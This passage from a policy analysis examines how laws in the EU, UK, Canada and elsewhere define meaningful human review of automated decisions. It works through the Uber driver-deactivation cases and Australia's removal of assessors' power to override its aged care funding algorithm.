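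Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to specify that token approvals do not count, or that a fairly limited review is enough.

The same Act sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. The police rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force may omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security or an ongoing investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore falls outside that definition if someone had such an opportunity, even if nobody used it.

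### Oversight as a product requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services.

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider must build in some measures where this is technically feasible, and may specify others for the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and notice when something goes wrong. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case, or stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation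 using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, meaning the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider has to enable the people overseeing the system to "remain aware" of this tendency. A warning on the screen might satisfy this modest duty without changing how often they disagree with the software.

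None of these provisions requires a person to make each decision. An office could buy a system with an excellent override function and never use the override. The AI Act comes closest to requiring human decisions in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

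The AI Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Mrs Pryor's points table would probably not count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to it. The two laws therefore complement each other, since the GDPR can require human involvement in the decision and the AI Act can ensure that the person has usable controls.

Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a separate omnibus on AI, now law, postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the deal behind the omnibus. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

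### Other countries

Canada has one of the clearest requirements for a human final decision, though it covers only federal departments. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire about a system's likely effects before using it. The answers place the system in one of four levels. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, which weakens the requirement. The directive is also government policy rather than a statute, so unlike the GDPR, it doesn't give applicants a right of their own.

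The table compares Canada's directive with the European rules and with laws elsewhere.

| Law and status | What triggers the duty | Person before or after the decision | Can the individual waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22, applies since 2018, amendment pending | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before, unless an exception applies; then usually after, on request | Explicit consent permits automation, but the right to human intervention remains |
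| UK: Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026 | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | After, on request; stricter rules for sensitive data | Consent can permit automation with sensitive data, but the safeguards remain |
| Canada: federal directive, in effect since 2019 | Federal administrative decision at impact level III or IV | A person makes the final decision | No; the department has the duty whatever the applicant wants |
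| Quebec: privacy reform known as Law 25, in force for these decisions since September 2023 | Decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | After; the person can put their case to a staff member able to review the decision | No consent exception, but review depends on the person coming forward |
| Brazil: data protection law, Article 20, in force since 2020 | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | After, on request; the reviewer need not be human | No consent exception, but the person must ask |
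| China: personal information law, Article 24, in force since November 2021 | Solely automated decision with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | The person may refuse the decision; the article sets no human review procedure | No consent exception, but the person must refuse |
| California: privacy regulations, duties begin January 2027 | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Before, through an opt-out, or after, through a human appeal | A contract cannot remove the right, but the person must use it |

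Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person". The government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a human review requirement, but the president vetoed it in 2019. A Brazilian bank can therefore use an automated system to review a complaint about an automated decision.

Quebec's rule applies even to decisions without serious effects, and it covers public bodies as well as companies. California's regulations apply only to businesses, and generally let them offer either an opt-out in advance or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Several American states have separate laws on how health insurers refuse to cover treatment.

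In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, but it delayed the law and then replaced it in May 2026. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new statute as much narrower, with a focus on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the attorney general has to finish the detailed rules before that date.

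The Colorado law is narrower overall, but its test for when it applies is better than most. It applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, so a company can't avoid it just by having a person sign off. Laws that apply only to "solely" or "exclusively" automated decisions give companies a reason to do that, unless a court interprets the law broadly, as in SCHUFA.

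The waiver column overstates people's control over these rights. Mrs Pryor could lose human review without signing a waiver if it is available only on request and she never asks. At its higher levels, Canada's directive avoids this by requiring the department to have a person decide her case whether or not she asks, though that person might still do no more than approve the score.

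## What makes a person's involvement meaningful

An official who must make the final decision can sign it without considering it. Regulators have therefore tried to define how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. Courts have begun to check whether the staff a company says were involved contributed anything to the decision.

### Three legal tests

In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating" human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies software-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. For human involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator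 fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a 2025 draft in which the Dutch authority went a little further, arguing that reviewers must also use their authority to overrule the software when a case warrants it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published more detailed draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

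The ICO expects meaningful human involvement for every person an organisation makes a decision about. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the remaining cases. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision, so a later appeal does not count. Designing the system does not count either. Organisations should record how the reviewer took part. They must also consider how much a decision relies on profiling, since reviewers can find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge.

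This guidance may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, with a final version to follow. The guidance will then inform a statutory code of practice, which the ICO was still preparing in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more briefly. The person must know how to interpret and use the software's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that makes a significant decision without such a person must follow the rules on automated decisions.

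The three tests overlap a good deal, and their requirements fit under four conditions.

| Condition | EU guidelines (2018) | UK draft guidance (2026) | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision before it takes effect | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Information | Competence, and all the relevant data | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks; the data and factors behind the decision | Ability to interpret the output; the output and other relevant information |
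| Independent judgement | Actual influence on the result, beyond a token gesture | Active review of each person's case | A decision based on the reviewer's own analysis |
| Time | No explicit requirement | Review early enough to change the result, but no minimum time for each case | No explicit requirement |

In Mrs Pryor's case, the officer has power if he can replace five hours with ten himself. He has the information if he can see the assessor's note about her bad mornings and knows that the points table didn't take it into account. Competence is part of this condition, because the file is little use to him if he can't interpret it. He exercises independent judgement if he forms his own view of what she needs, and he needs enough time to do so.

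The officer needs all four. If he can't change the result, even a week with the file won't help Mrs Pryor. He also can't use full authority to help her if he never learns about the bad mornings.

The legal tests cover the time allowed for review less well than any other condition. The UK draft guidance specifies when the review must happen but not how long it should take. A care office could write a policy that matches the guidance closely and still give its officers ninety seconds a file. A regulator could object that nobody can consider all the relevant data in ninety seconds, but it would have to infer that from the other requirements.

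### The reviewer's motives

Philosophers and computer scientists have instead asked what a person needs in order to prevent harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose that the overseer must have causal power over the system and its effects, "epistemic access" to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Causal power and epistemic access closely match power and information in the legal tests. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it through. An officer may lack it at the end of a long shift, when he suspects a score is wrong but can't concentrate long enough to do anything about it.

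The larger addition is that the reviewer must have fitting intentions. Suppose the officer has full authority, good training, the whole file and an hour to read it. He notices Mrs Pryor's bad mornings, but he leaves her with five hours of care because he wants a promotion and his manager ranks staff by how little care they award. He could meet every criterion in the UK draft, yet his review doesn't protect her, because he isn't trying to find out what she needs. An officer who gives everyone ten hours of care to avoid arguments has the same fault.

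Intentions are hard to prove, so lawyers have good reason to be wary of a test based on them. An organisation's incentives are much easier to examine. A regulator can ask whether staff lose pay for disagreeing with the software, or whether each disagreement triggers an investigation, as in Nevada's plan for unemployment referees. The condition of independent judgement should cover such incentives, since someone who is penalised or investigated for every disagreement isn't free to judge.

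Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) partly in response to the debate about autonomous weapons. They look at the whole arrangement of people and machines. Under their "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts around it and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Under "tracing", it must be possible to follow an outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognised their own moral responsibility for it.

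Suppose legislators wanted home care decisions to reflect what people can do on the worst mornings of an ordinary week. A points table that leaves out those mornings fails the tracking condition, even if a conscientious officer signs every result. If the office corrected the table, and the manager who approved it understood it and accepted responsibility for it, the system could meet both conditions without anyone reviewing each case.

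The ICO would still call those decisions solely automated, since designing a system doesn't count as involvement. This is compatible with the philosophical account because the law protects Mrs Pryor when nobody has considered her case, while the account is about whether human purposes govern the system as a whole. An office could meet either standard and fail the other. The account of meaningful human control is most useful as a warning that a reviewer at the end can't make up for a table that measures the wrong thing, unless he has the power and information to depart from it.

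### Symbolic review at Uber and Ola

After Uber shut several drivers in the UK and Portugal out of its app over suspected fraud, the Amsterdam courts had to decide whether its human review was real. Uber argued that people had made the decisions. It said that a team of risk specialists in Kraków investigated such cases, and that two of them had to agree before a driver permanently lost his account. The Amsterdam district court accepted this in March 2021.

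The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found that the reviews were only symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, or that they had heard the drivers' side before deciding. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

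The ruling shows that the number of reviewers matters little. Two people had to approve each dismissal, but Uber couldn't show what either of them had contributed. The court effectively expected the company to prove that its review was meaningful, which is fair because a dismissed driver has no way of knowing what happened in an office in Kraków.

On the same day, the court ruled on other automated systems at Uber and at Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. Across the cases, it treated ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud probability scores as automated decisions. A platform that assigns rides within seconds can hardly have a person consider each one, so in practice protection against such decisions has to come from explanations and a way to contest the result.

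Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023).

An earlier victory for drivers is weaker evidence about human review. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* (2021) reports that in April 2021 a court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver. Uber had not appeared in court, so the judges never tested its account of what its staff did.

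### The fine of €824,990,000

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over drivers it had blocked between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to France's regulator, the CNIL, through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

The official summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, is *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It describes software that temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the software deactivated the account permanently. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.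 The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

The missing safeguard was therefore a person who looked at the case before the driver lost access. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, lists unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them among the signs of supposed fraud. A reviewer might have asked whether a road was closed, or why a driver had cancelled. Drivers could dispute a suspension later, but by then they had stopped earning.

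Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently deactivated those drivers without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivation for low ratings, which contradicts the regulator. It called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It added that it had dropped the policies in question years ago, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

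The regulator's case looks strongest on the temporary suspensions. Uber replied that these were short and could be disputed, which is not a claim that a person reviewed them first. The dispute over permanent deactivation is harder to assess from outside because the official summary includes the regulator's finding but not the evidence for it.

The number of drivers affected has little bearing on whether anyone reviewed their cases, though it may affect the size of the fine. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

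The 2023 judgment is more instructive than the fine for an organisation that already has reviewers, because the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a review that Uber said had happened was good enough. In the case that led to the fine, the regulator found no review at all.

### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO found that employers can be wrong about whether a person is making the decision. Its *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk about their automated hiring tools between March 2025 and January 2026. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them regarded the tools as decision support, mainly because they believed a person was meaningfully involved. The evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making decisions without meaningful human involvement.

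The employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, which neither audited them nor chose them at random, so nobody can calculate from this finding how many British employers make the same mistake. But volunteers are probably more confident than average that they comply with the law, which makes the finding more worrying.

The difficulty was greatest when employers rejected people. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each application would need 833 hours, or about 22 weeks of full-time work. Automated scoring is attractive because it avoids most of that work.

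Automated screening saves employers time mainly on the applicants they reject. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that someone with a high score may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while an employer may reject someone below the threshold before a recruiter can look at the application. The rejected applicants, who had more to gain from human review, then never get it, even if the employer can accurately say that a manager meets everyone it hires.

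Because these employers did not realize they were making automated decisions, they had not put the legal safeguards in place, and many had not told applicants that software might reject them. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good starting point.

The findings also cast doubt on more reassuring figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84 per cent said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. In a separate survey, 1 per cent of UK businesses said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO infers from this that many systems keep some human involvement. But the recruiters believed the same of their own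 tools, so organisations' descriptions of themselves are poor evidence that the involvement is meaningful.

Some automatic rejections fall outside the UK test. The ICO says that a yes-or-no question about an applicant's right to work does not produce a "decision", because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. A care office might make the same argument about its points table, but it would probably fail. Combining answers about someone's walking, memory and medicines evaluates the person, and the ICO says a system that evaluates benefit entitlement through profiling makes a decision. The boundary is unclear, though, and an office with a much simpler rule would have a better argument.

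### Whether a decision needs a mental process

European and British law can give people extra protection when no human thought goes into a decision about them. An Australian court once concluded that, without human thought, there had been no decision at all.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that the tax office sent in 2014 to Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest. The letter said that the office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid, but the office later claimed that he still owed interest. An officer had entered information into a computer system that generated the letter from a template, and had not meant to waive the interest.

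Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had concluded that Mr Pintarich should be excused from paying the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that once an agency had communicated an outcome, it should not be able to disown it because of what an official had or hadn't been thinking.

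The dissent seems better suited to a system that sends out thousands of letters. If software wrote to Mrs Pryor granting her ten hours of care, the office could later use the majority's reasoning to argue that nobody had decided to grant them. If the letter refused her care, a court or tribunal that can review only "decisions" might have nothing to review.

*Pintarich* is narrower than this may suggest, because it concerned a mistaken letter and no statute had authorised the computer to waive the interest. Parliament can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's result counts as an official's decision, as Australian social security law does. That gives people a decision to challenge, though it doesn't mean anyone thought about their case.

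### Hard cases

Suppose an officer receives a list of 200 results each afternoon and can approve them all with one click. If he has read every file, the single click does no harm, because he has considered each person. If he reads ten files and approves the rest unread, the other 190 decisions are solely automated under the UK draft, even though he was free to open those files. Having the software select the ten most doubtful cases would be a sensible use of his time, but it wouldn't help Mrs Pryor if her file looked normal, and her 15 points contained no obvious inconsistency.

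If an agency has a person review only its refusals, the people refused can still get meaningful human involvement, as long as the reviewer meets the four conditions. The approvals remain automated, however, and the ICO treats both approving and refusing a benefit as significant decisions. The agency would therefore still owe the legal safeguards to the people it approves, though few of them would have reason to complain.

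Having a person review only refusals suits benefits better than jobs. The reviewer can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, which may be a reasonable preference in home care. But when there are 100 jobs, each refusal the reviewer overturns takes a place from another applicant. The ICO asks employers to apply human involvement consistently to all candidates within a stage of hiring, which would rule out reviewing only those who were refused.

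The ICO says that a decision remains automated if a person only enters the data and the system does the rest. It contrasts this with a human resources manager who reads an automated record of an employee's late arrivals and then decides whether to issue a warning. The manager can accept the record and still decide against a warning. Mrs Pryor's assessor uses more skill than a clerk copying figures, but she has no comparable choice about the hours. She could influence the result through the answers she ticks, but only by hiding her reasons, and the law shouldn't treat that as meaningful involvement.

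A reviewer who has agreed with the software 500 times in a row is the hardest case to judge, because he may be inattentive or the software may have been right every time. If the software is wrong in one case in 100, and its errors are independent, the chance of 500 correct results in a row is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. His record would then be strong evidence that he had missed something. If the software is wrong in one case in 1,000, the chance is about 61 per cent, so a careful reviewer would usually agree every time.

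The rate at which a reviewer agrees with the automated result doesn't by itself show whether the review is meaningful. That depends on whether the reviewer would have noticed a wrong result and changed it, which an organisation can test directly by measuring the reviewer's performance on cases with known errors. It can also keep evidence of the reviewer's reasoning, such as the questions put to applicants and the facts checked. Such evidence may be the best answer to a court that suspects, after SCHUFA, that the score effectively determines the decision. Uber described its procedure to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal but gave too little evidence of what its reviewers had actually done.

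## The power to change the outcome: Australia's aged care assessments

A reviewer who notices a wrong result can correct it only if they have the authority to change it. In Australia, an aged care assessor may spend three hours with an older person and conclude that the software has assigned that person too little home care. Since 1 November 2025, neither the assessor nor the official who approves the services has had the power to change that result.

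The software is the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a questionnaire whose answers feed two algorithms. One sets a person's funding under Support at Home, the national home care programme, and the other affects how soon they receive it. Support at Home replaced Home Care Packages when the Aged Care Act 2024 came into force, the same day assessors lost the power to change the outcome.

### From the visit to the budget

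An assessor first interviews the older person, usually face to face. Officials told a Senate hearing that about 24 per cent of assessments took place over the phone, where an assessor can't watch someone climb a step (*What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic).

The assessor enters answers about the person's abilities, health and circumstances. If these suggest a particular problem, she can also use any of 11 standard tests and questionnaires that researchers have validated. The trial version included scales for incontinence and depression, an index of mobility and a cognitive assessment designed for Indigenous Australians.

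The assessor can also add notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Officials told the senators that feeding the notes into the calculation was "not practical". They said the notes help the assessor write a support plan, which recommends services. The notes can therefore affect how someone spends their budget, but not its size.

The calculation has three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails, talking points and reviews that the department released under freedom of information law. The first layer identifies what the person can do for herself. The second accounts for how far existing help meets her needs, so having a daughter who cooks every evening could presumably lower the result. The third adds "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with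 similar abilities and help.

The Aged Care Rules 2025, made under the new Act, spell out the first two layers. In October 2025 an official explained in an email that the third consists of regression equations, which take their weights from past data and do not appear in the Rules. An applicant therefore couldn't have worked out her own level from the Rules alone. These equations make the IAT partly a statistical model, but the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also fairly calls it a rules-based algorithm, since the equations are fixed and the same answers always give the same level.

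The algorithm may classify someone as ineligible, direct them to a separate programme of basic support, or place them in one of eight levels. When the programme began, annual budgets ran from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a guide from the care provider Trilogy Care. Level 3 was worth A$21,966 and level 4 A$29,696, so someone the algorithm wrongly placed at level 3 instead of level 4 would lose A$7,730 a year.

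A separate algorithm then assigns a priority category, because there are fewer places than eligible people. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that at the end of June 2026, urgent applicants received funding within a month, medium-priority applicants waited five to six months, and standard-priority applicants waited seven to eight. Being given the wrong priority can therefore leave someone without the right budget for half a year.

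The last person involved is the assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve services. The delegate reads the completed assessment but must accept the level.

### Who sets the level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has given incompatible accounts of who decides a person's level of ongoing home support. In an email of 14 October 2025, officials wrote that delegates would in practice decide people's levels, using the IAT and following the Rules. But the department's public statement on automation lists the level as an automated decision and contrasts it with other classifications, which delegates make. The department's arrangements for using software also cover priority categories and the allocation of places.

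Julia Atkinson, an official at the Senate hearing, gave a third account, saying that the algorithm's outcome was not the assessor's decision. In her view, the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, while the delegate provides "a point of check and balance" by making sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Senator David Pocock asked what the point was of a decision-maker who couldn't change what she was given. Officials could not tell the committee how many times delegates had challenged an outcome.

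The public statement describes the arrangement best. Checking the entries is useful, because a delegate who spots a wrong answer about bathing may substantially change someone's care. But when the answers are right, they determine the level even if the delegate disagrees with it, so the people who wrote the Rules and the equations have in effect made the final determination in advance.

Aged Care Minister Sam Rae claims more broadly that there has "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. That is true of the first stage, but the assessor has no say in how the answers determine funding, and the UK's draft guidance would not count the assessor's role as meaningful involvement.

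The assessor could raise borderline answers until level 4 appears, just as Mrs Pryor's assessor could have ticked "no" on bathing. Her records would then no longer describe the person accurately, and the department would lose data that might have exposed a fault in the algorithm. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens, but a ban on open disagreement gives assessors a reason to do it.

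### The override that remained

Internal talking points from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing show how it planned to tell assessors about the change. The department would issue a new edition of the assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new Act took effect, and ring the assessment organisations the same day. Managers would tell the organisations that anyone recommending ongoing home support had to accept the level the system generated.

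Assessors could still override the result to recommend certain short-term services (restorative care, end-of-life care and transition care). They could also override it to recommend residential care for someone who was not also getting ongoing home support. The manual's example of a forbidden override was moving someone from level 3 to level 4. In case anyone asked about an exception for First Nations people, the department prepared the answer that there would be none, but that assessors should consider the culturally appropriate tests within the IAT.

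The override function stayed in the software, but assessors who used it would be prompted for a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use. The department would raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations when managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. The contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Audit Office, so the organisations have a strong commercial reason to stop their staff overriding.

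For ongoing home care, assessors had a working override control that they were not allowed to use. The restriction is in section 81-10 of the Rules, so managers can't waive it.

Well before this, in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget, the government had decided to remove the override, according to officials at the Senate hearing. Aged Care Guide, reporting on another Senate hearing, says the government did not consult care providers or consumer advocates first.

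### What the trial of 22,002 assessments tested

The department's talking points included a suggested answer for anyone who asked how it knew the algorithm would get the result right if assessors could no longer use clinical judgement to change it. The answer was that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments, that assessors use their judgement when they complete the form, and that the department would keep reviewing the algorithm.

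A three-month national trial that began in April 2023 collected 22,002 completed assessments, which the department wanted as data for developing a classification system. In a small "living lab" trial in 2022, assessors had tried the tool on actors playing older people, and they could still override the result. A large sample can help designers estimate weights, but its size doesn't show how often the finished algorithm puts people at the right level.

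Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the trial for the department. It assessed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments, but did not review the modelling. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without using it to determine anyone's funding. It said an important limit on its opinion was that a person might still make the final funding decision. It described the question of whether the system would work well enough to remove that person as "out of scope".

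The review also found little data on some conditions. Assessors had used the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression in under 3 per cent of cases each, or fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. That is more worrying, because memory loss is common among older people and easy to miss in a short conversation.

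None of this proves that the later algorithm is inaccurate. The department has since said that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 informed changes to it. But Taylor Fry's review can't support removing the override, because the firm declined to consider that question. If the department recorded the overrides made before November 2025, it could learn where assessors thought the tool failed, and independent clinicians could judge whether the assessors were right.

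A commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 validated tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the IAT combines them. For example, if an assessor used three tools, each wrong one time in ten and independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be about 27 per cent. But the argument is only partly convincing, because assessors do not use every tool on every person and many errors would be too small to change the level. The commentary's better point is that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare.

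### The government's case

The government's best argument is that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, another official at the Senate hearing, said that people with similar clinical needs had very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, 20 to 25 per cent of the Home Care Packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest level in the old scheme, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Differences in age and frailty between populations probably don't explain such a large gap.

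This is good evidence for a standard tool but weaker evidence for a ban on exceptions, because the department could have asked assessors for written reasons, published each organisation's override rate and investigated the outliers. Its software already prompted for a reason.

The government also says that the old scheme misallocated money. Rae has put the amount at A$4 billion, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Pugh was more careful, describing the A$4 billion as unspent funds and saying that some people had received more than they needed. The figure doesn't show how much money assessors gave to the wrong people, because people may leave money unspent even if their budgets weren't too large, for example because they couldn't find a care worker or were saving it for a worse year.

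The third argument is speed. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports that Rae said in October 2026 that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months in the old system. This compares a typical current wait with a very long one under the old system. The Audit Office gives a fairer starting point, an average of 53.5 days in October 2025, excluding assessments in hospitals. From there, the improvement is smaller but still considerable, although an average and a median are not quite the same measure.

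The queue for an assessment has also shortened, from about 113,150 people in October 2025 to 98,606 at the end of March 2026. The Weekly Source (2026) also reports that another 100,191 people had been found eligible by March but were still waiting for ongoing support at their approved level. Their wait depends heavily on how many places the government funds, and the 83,000 additional places it released in 2025-26 would have shortened waits whether or not assessors could override anything.

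Labor, the governing party, argues that restoring the override would bring back delays. Senator Anita Green said that a broad, unfettered discretion would risk undermining fairness and delay access to care. An assessor who has already spent hours with someone would need little extra time to change one field and explain why. But the concern about delay is reasonable, because families might press assessors for a change and organisations would have to handle the resulting disputes. The government has not published an estimate of the delay.

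### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, in which the opposition politician David Batt argues for restoring the override, says people made 989 such requests in the five months after 1 November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. That is about fourteen times as many a month. A new programme and a new Act began at the same time, which may explain some of the increase.

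Rae has stressed that the proportion is small. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), a transcript from 4 June, he said that about half of one per cent of assessments went to review, and that assessors had completed more than 130,000 in the March quarter alone. But the share of people who ask for a review is a poor measure of how many received a wrong result, because someone who receives level 3 has no easy way to know that another assessor would have wanted level 4.

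The figures on review outcomes changed quickly. When officials appeared at the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests and finalised 181, 24 of which had led to a different decision. By the later count in Aged Care Guide, reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 more had no legal standing.

Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions they affirmed or altered, but the decisions they changed made up 24 per cent of all requests in that count. Neither figure is an error rate for the whole system, because people with good reason to complain are more likely to request a review. The changes also don't show that reviewers disagreed with the algorithm. If the Rules bind reviewers as they bind delegates, reviewers probably changed levels mostly because an answer in the assessment was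 wrong.

Simple mistakes have a quicker remedy, since a delegate who finds an error in an assessment can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. The government changed the correction process in June 2026, but HelloCare judged the change insufficient in *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). The same article mentions a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait that resulted from his assessment. A correction would have helped him only if somebody had entered a wrong answer, and no one can say whether earlier care would have prolonged his life.

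### The bill and the alternative

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result if they judged, on clinical grounds, that it was wrong, and would require more detailed decision notices. Green was right that this is a broad power, since the assessor alone would judge whether there was an error. But "unfettered" overstates it, because an assessor would have no basis for changing a result just to be generous.

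The Senate passed the bill against Labor's opposition, Egan (2026) reported on 2 July in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. In the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, the government shut down debate and the bill stalled. On 19 August the Greens, the Coalition and the crossbench backed a Senate motion calling on the government to abolish the IAT. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee has also been examining Support at Home since November 2025. The inquiry's subjects include access to services, co-payments and financial hardship (*Support at Home Program*, 2025).

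Rae offered an escalation route instead. In a second interview, on 2 July, he said that the government still had to consult on what would trigger it, but that he expected it to apply to "a very small number of assessments" (*Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). Parliament has since legislated for the route, which is due to open on 11 January 2027.

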